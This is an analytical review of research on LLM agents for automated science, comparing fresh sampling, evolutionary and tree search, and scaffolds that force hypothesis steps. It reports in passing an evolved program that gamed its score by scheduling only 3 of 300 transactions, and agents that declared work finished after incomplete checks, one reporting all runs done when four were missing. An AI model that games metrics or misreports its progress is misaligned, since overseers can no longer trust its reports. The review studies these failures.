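The results justify Smith's use of fresh samples as a baseline, but they don't show that iteration is useless. With equal numbers of attempts, evolution matched or beat sampling in all 15 pairings, even after Oved and colleagues removed programs that had cheated. (One had appeared to score five times as high as sampling by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions.) Smith's full scaffold did worse than sampling with equal numbers of attempts, even though it used about seven times as many tokens. Its poor result may therefore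 come from the scaffold itself or from the short runs, rather than from iteration in general.

### Fresh starts or further steps

Many searches combine fresh starts with refinement. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, divided a fixed number of model calls into $T$ generations of $N$ programs each. After every generation, the best program so far became the starting point for the next $N$. With $T = 1$, all the calls are fresh attempts, and with $N = 1$, they form a single chain of revisions.

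With 128 calls, the best division beat fresh attempts by up to 0.119, on a scale where 1 is the best published result. The gain was much smaller where scores were already close to the maximum. To describe the trade-off, Xing and colleagues fitted a formula that amounts to

$$1-V \approx k\,N^{\,b}\,T^{\,a + c\ln N}$$

where $V$ is the average score, so that $1-V$ is the remaining gap to the best published result, and $k$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants for each model and task. Because $N$ also appears in the exponent of $T$, the value of further generations can depend on the number of programs in each.

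When an eight-billion-parameter model packed circles into a square, using the budget for more generations or for more programs per generation worked about equally well. Doubling the generations cut the gap by 34% with one program per generation, and doubling the programs cut it by 29% with one generation. On a task about spacing points, doubling the generations cut the gap by 13% with one program per generation and by 29% with 16.

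A likely reason is that a task may have one good approach that the model rarely tries. If 5% of fresh attempts use that approach, 16 attempts have a 56% chance of finding it. Refinement helps much more once an attempt has found it, because even many edits to a wrong approach won't produce a good solution. Motif finding is probably not such a task, since its standard methods are well known.

This evidence has two limits. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the lead of 0.119 is somewhat exaggerated because it comes from the division that turned out best.

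The best division also changes with the budget. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues found that one evolutionary system came last of three on the data-transfer task when each had a single run, but first when each had 40 runs and kept the best. Another system did best on a scheduling task with 40 iterations per run, and iterations beyond that wasted its budget. Smith tested every arm at 15 iterations and compared their average results. The arms might rank differently if each had ten runs and kept the best.

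### Google's tree search for scientific software

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva et al., 2025) describes the system most similar to The Little Scientist in bioinformatics. Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) has a language model rewrite programs to raise their score. ERA keeps every program in a tree. To choose the next one to rewrite, it ranks the programs by score and adds a bonus that shrinks as a program and its descendants receive more attempts. This lets it return to an older program when the newer ones stop improving.

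One of ERA's tasks was to combine measurements of gene activity in single cells from different laboratories, removing technical differences while keeping biological ones. It produced 87 methods, and 40 of them beat every published method on a public leaderboard. ERA's search and final test used separate data, unlike the search for Delta V. *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), a commentary by a developer of bioinformatics tools, says these gains are real but warns that a lead on a leaderboard may not carry over to other data.

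The best method supports Smith's remark about remixing, since it combined two existing methods, ComBat and BBKNN. It scored 14% higher than the best published method. A referee in the journal *Nature*'s *Peer Review File* (2026) wanted a completely different approach instead of a recombination. Still, of 55 deliberate pairings of methods, 24 beat both of the methods they came from. Google's researchers also put summaries of published methods into the prompt, so the model wasn't limited to methods it had learned in training.

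Aygün and colleagues compared the tree search with keeping the best of many separate attempts, using five models. A higher score is better for the single-cell task, and a lower error is better for a second task, forecasting the spread of disease:

| Model | Single-cell score, separate attempts | Single-cell score, tree search | Forecast error, separate attempts | Forecast error, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
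| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.631 | 0.655 | 106.6 | 93.1 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.613 | 0.633 | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.650 | 0.658 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.674 | 0.667 | 78.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.646 | 0.664 | 92.4 | 72.7 |

Tree search did better than separate attempts in nine of the ten comparisons. Results from repeated experiments typically differ by about 0.01 on the first task and about 1 on the second, so chance could explain both gaps for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the one gap that favours separate attempts. The other seven gaps favour tree search.

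Another referee had asked for equal budgets, but it is less clear that the two methods had them. Aygün and colleagues mention 1,000 separate attempts in one place and 128 search steps in another. If these were the two budgets, the costs may have been similar, because a fresh attempt cost about a sixth as much as an evolutionary one in Oved and colleagues' runs. If each method had 128 attempts, the tree search probably used more tokens.

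ERA's success is evidence for iteration, but not for Smith's scientific-method steps. The model receives an earlier program with its score and rewrites the program. The search algorithm does not require the model to predict a result or explain a failed prediction.

### Whether agents revise their beliefs

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) offers the best support for Smith's claim about reasoning. The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, with tasks ranging from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a solution. They labelled each step in a sample of the agents' written reasoning records, using categories such as hypothesis, test, evidence and change of belief. In 68% of these records, the agent obtained evidence but did not use it. In only 26% did it revise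 a belief after a contradictory result.

Differences between models mattered far more than the scaffold. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for 1.5%. But the two scaffolds in the study differed mainly in how the agent requested its tools. Neither required the agent to predict results or reconcile them with its beliefs, so the 1.5% doesn't measure the effect of a scaffold like Smith's.

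In a further experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents part of the record of a successful earlier run. One or two steps were enough to help with routine workflows, but on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

The labels may miss evidence that a model uses but doesn't mention. A test can avoid that problem by changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports such a test on biological data, in which agents often kept their original answer. Claude agents averaged 95% on ordinary accuracy but only 41% when their answers had to follow the evidence.

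Hiding the names of the genes made the agents more responsive to reversed evidence. They could analyse the data, but what they already knew about a named gene sometimes overrode their analysis. This closely fits Smith's remark about the weights. The Little Scientist's diagnostics name each TF, so a simple test would be to replace the names with arbitrary codes and see whether the agent's changes follow the results more closely.

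Other studies suggest that models can update their beliefs but do not reliably do so. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether models follow Bayes' rule, which specifies how a probability should change after new evidence. Models that answered without reasoning broke the rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the correct probabilities when the problem gave enough information to determine them, and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of data. The paper suggests that software for managing a model's beliefs may therefore be unnecessary.

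*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) takes the opposite approach by requiring an agent to state a hypothesis, test it, record the evidence and update a numerical belief. The agent completed the full cycle, which is a counterexample to the idea that agents can't follow such a procedure, and the record would help a person check the work. The agent's initial beliefs were similar for hypotheses that it later accepted and rejected, while its final beliefs clearly separated the two groups. But the agent itself decided what the evidence meant, so the separation doesn't show that its final beliefs were correct. Smith's scaffolded agents also followed their procedure, and it didn't raise their scores.

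### Feedback that shows where to look

In *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that repeated sampling is a symptom of poor feedback. They draw on fuzz testing, which looks for bugs by running a program on many altered inputs. Most inputs reveal no bug, so a fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reaches and keeps altering the ones that reach new code. They want research agents to have a similar signal of partial progress, along with a separate final test that the agents can't optimize against.

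They tried this on an agent that had to discover the laws of a simulated physical world. After every experiment, a script calculated how badly the agent's current law fitted its data and which conditions it had not yet explored. The agent had to acknowledge both readings in a sentence before doing anything else. In a world with three hidden kinds of particle, the agent noticed that its law's errors were far larger than the noise and began to test whether the kinds behaved differently. Its final explanation scored 1.0, compared with 0.4 in a run without the readings. The pass mark was 0.75.

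This comparison covers two runs, and He and colleagues call it an existence proof rather than an evaluation. It doesn't support the claim in their abstract that feedback is the central bottleneck in automated research. Their main prediction, that such feedback beats repeated sampling at equal cost, still needs a controlled test.

Smith's experiment is not quite that test, because a table of AUROCs by TF breaks down the final score but doesn't measure whether an experiment has ruled out an explanation or explored something new. The worked example also includes a forced step. The agent ignored the same readings for an entire run when they were at the top of the prompt, and used them only when it had to respond. Forcing an agent to look at a calculated fact may therefore be more useful than forcing it to explain why its own guess was wrong.

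### Stronger models and open problems

GLM-4.7 was not among the strongest models of 2026, and stronger models differ in how much they gain from iteration. GPT-5's separate attempts on the single-cell task were already good enough that tree search added nothing. But Gemini 3.1 Pro improved the most in the forecasting comparison. Better models may need less iteration on easy tasks and make better use of it on hard ones.

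Strong agents also have trouble checking their own work. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents open research problems, with substantial computing power and up to five retries. All 105 submissions were incomplete or fell short of the scientist's standard. Agents often took a limited check as proof that they had finished. Claude Fable 5, for example, checked its work against an incomplete list of experiments, so it reported that everything was done when four runs were missing.

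Mathematics provides the strongest evidence against a broad reading of Smith's conclusion. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that systems that produce and score many candidates have found better bounds for problems that had been open for decades. Gideoni and colleagues improved the best known bound on one problem even with random sampling, using a model whose training data ended months before AlphaEvolve's developers announced the same improvement.

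A new bound can't have been in the training data, so if Smith means that models cannot reach results beyond what they were trained on, the claim is false. Smith may only mean that everything a model does depends on abilities it gained in training. That is true, but it would be true whatever the model discovered, so it sets no limit on automated research.

Sampling and selection can also produce new knowledge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues this from cases such as AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It rediscovered opening patterns that people had developed over centuries, then replaced some with its own, which professional players now study. AlphaGo Zero changed its weights as it learned, which Smith's agents cannot do, but the case still shows that a system can get far by trying things and keeping what works.

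The mathematical results don't show whether requiring hypothesis steps helps, because they don't compare the same model with and without required predictions. An automatic test can also pick out one success among thousands of failures. Gideoni and colleagues cite later work in which a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs for open problems. A frontier model might solve problems far beyond GLM-4.7 and still gain nothing from Smith's scaffold. Repeating Smith's experiment with such a model would test this directly.

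### When each test is expensive

All of Smith's evidence comes from a task where a test takes seconds. Fang and colleagues contrast program search, where mathematicians and programmers can check huge numbers of candidates at almost no cost, with biomedical research, where experiments are slow and expensive and each one gives only part of the answer.

When experiments are slow, choosing them well can save far more time than the choice takes. Suppose exactly one of 64 genes controls a reaction, and each experiment can show whether a chosen group of genes contains it. Testing the genes one by one takes about 32 experiments on average, while testing half of the remaining candidates each time takes six. Halving the candidates saves about 26 seconds if each experiment takes a second, but about six months if each takes a week.

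Long before language models, a robot called Adam used the scientific method to study the functions of yeast genes, as King (2026) describes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. Adam held competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, carried out the experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King credits Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycle of hypotheses and physical experiments. Adam shows that an explicit scientific method can work in a machine, but it made its choices using formal logic and probability, whereas Smith's agent writes its hypotheses and explanations in ordinary language.

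The extra cost of a scaffold is also easier to justify in a laboratory, where tests are expensive. At the average token price in Smith's first version, a full-scaffold run of 15 attempts costs about $64 more than 15 fresh draws. That is poor value when tests are free, but if each test cost $500, avoiding one unnecessary experiment per run would more than cover the difference. To do that, the scaffold would have to help the agent predict which experiments are worth running, and the predictions of Smith's agents did not improve with experience.
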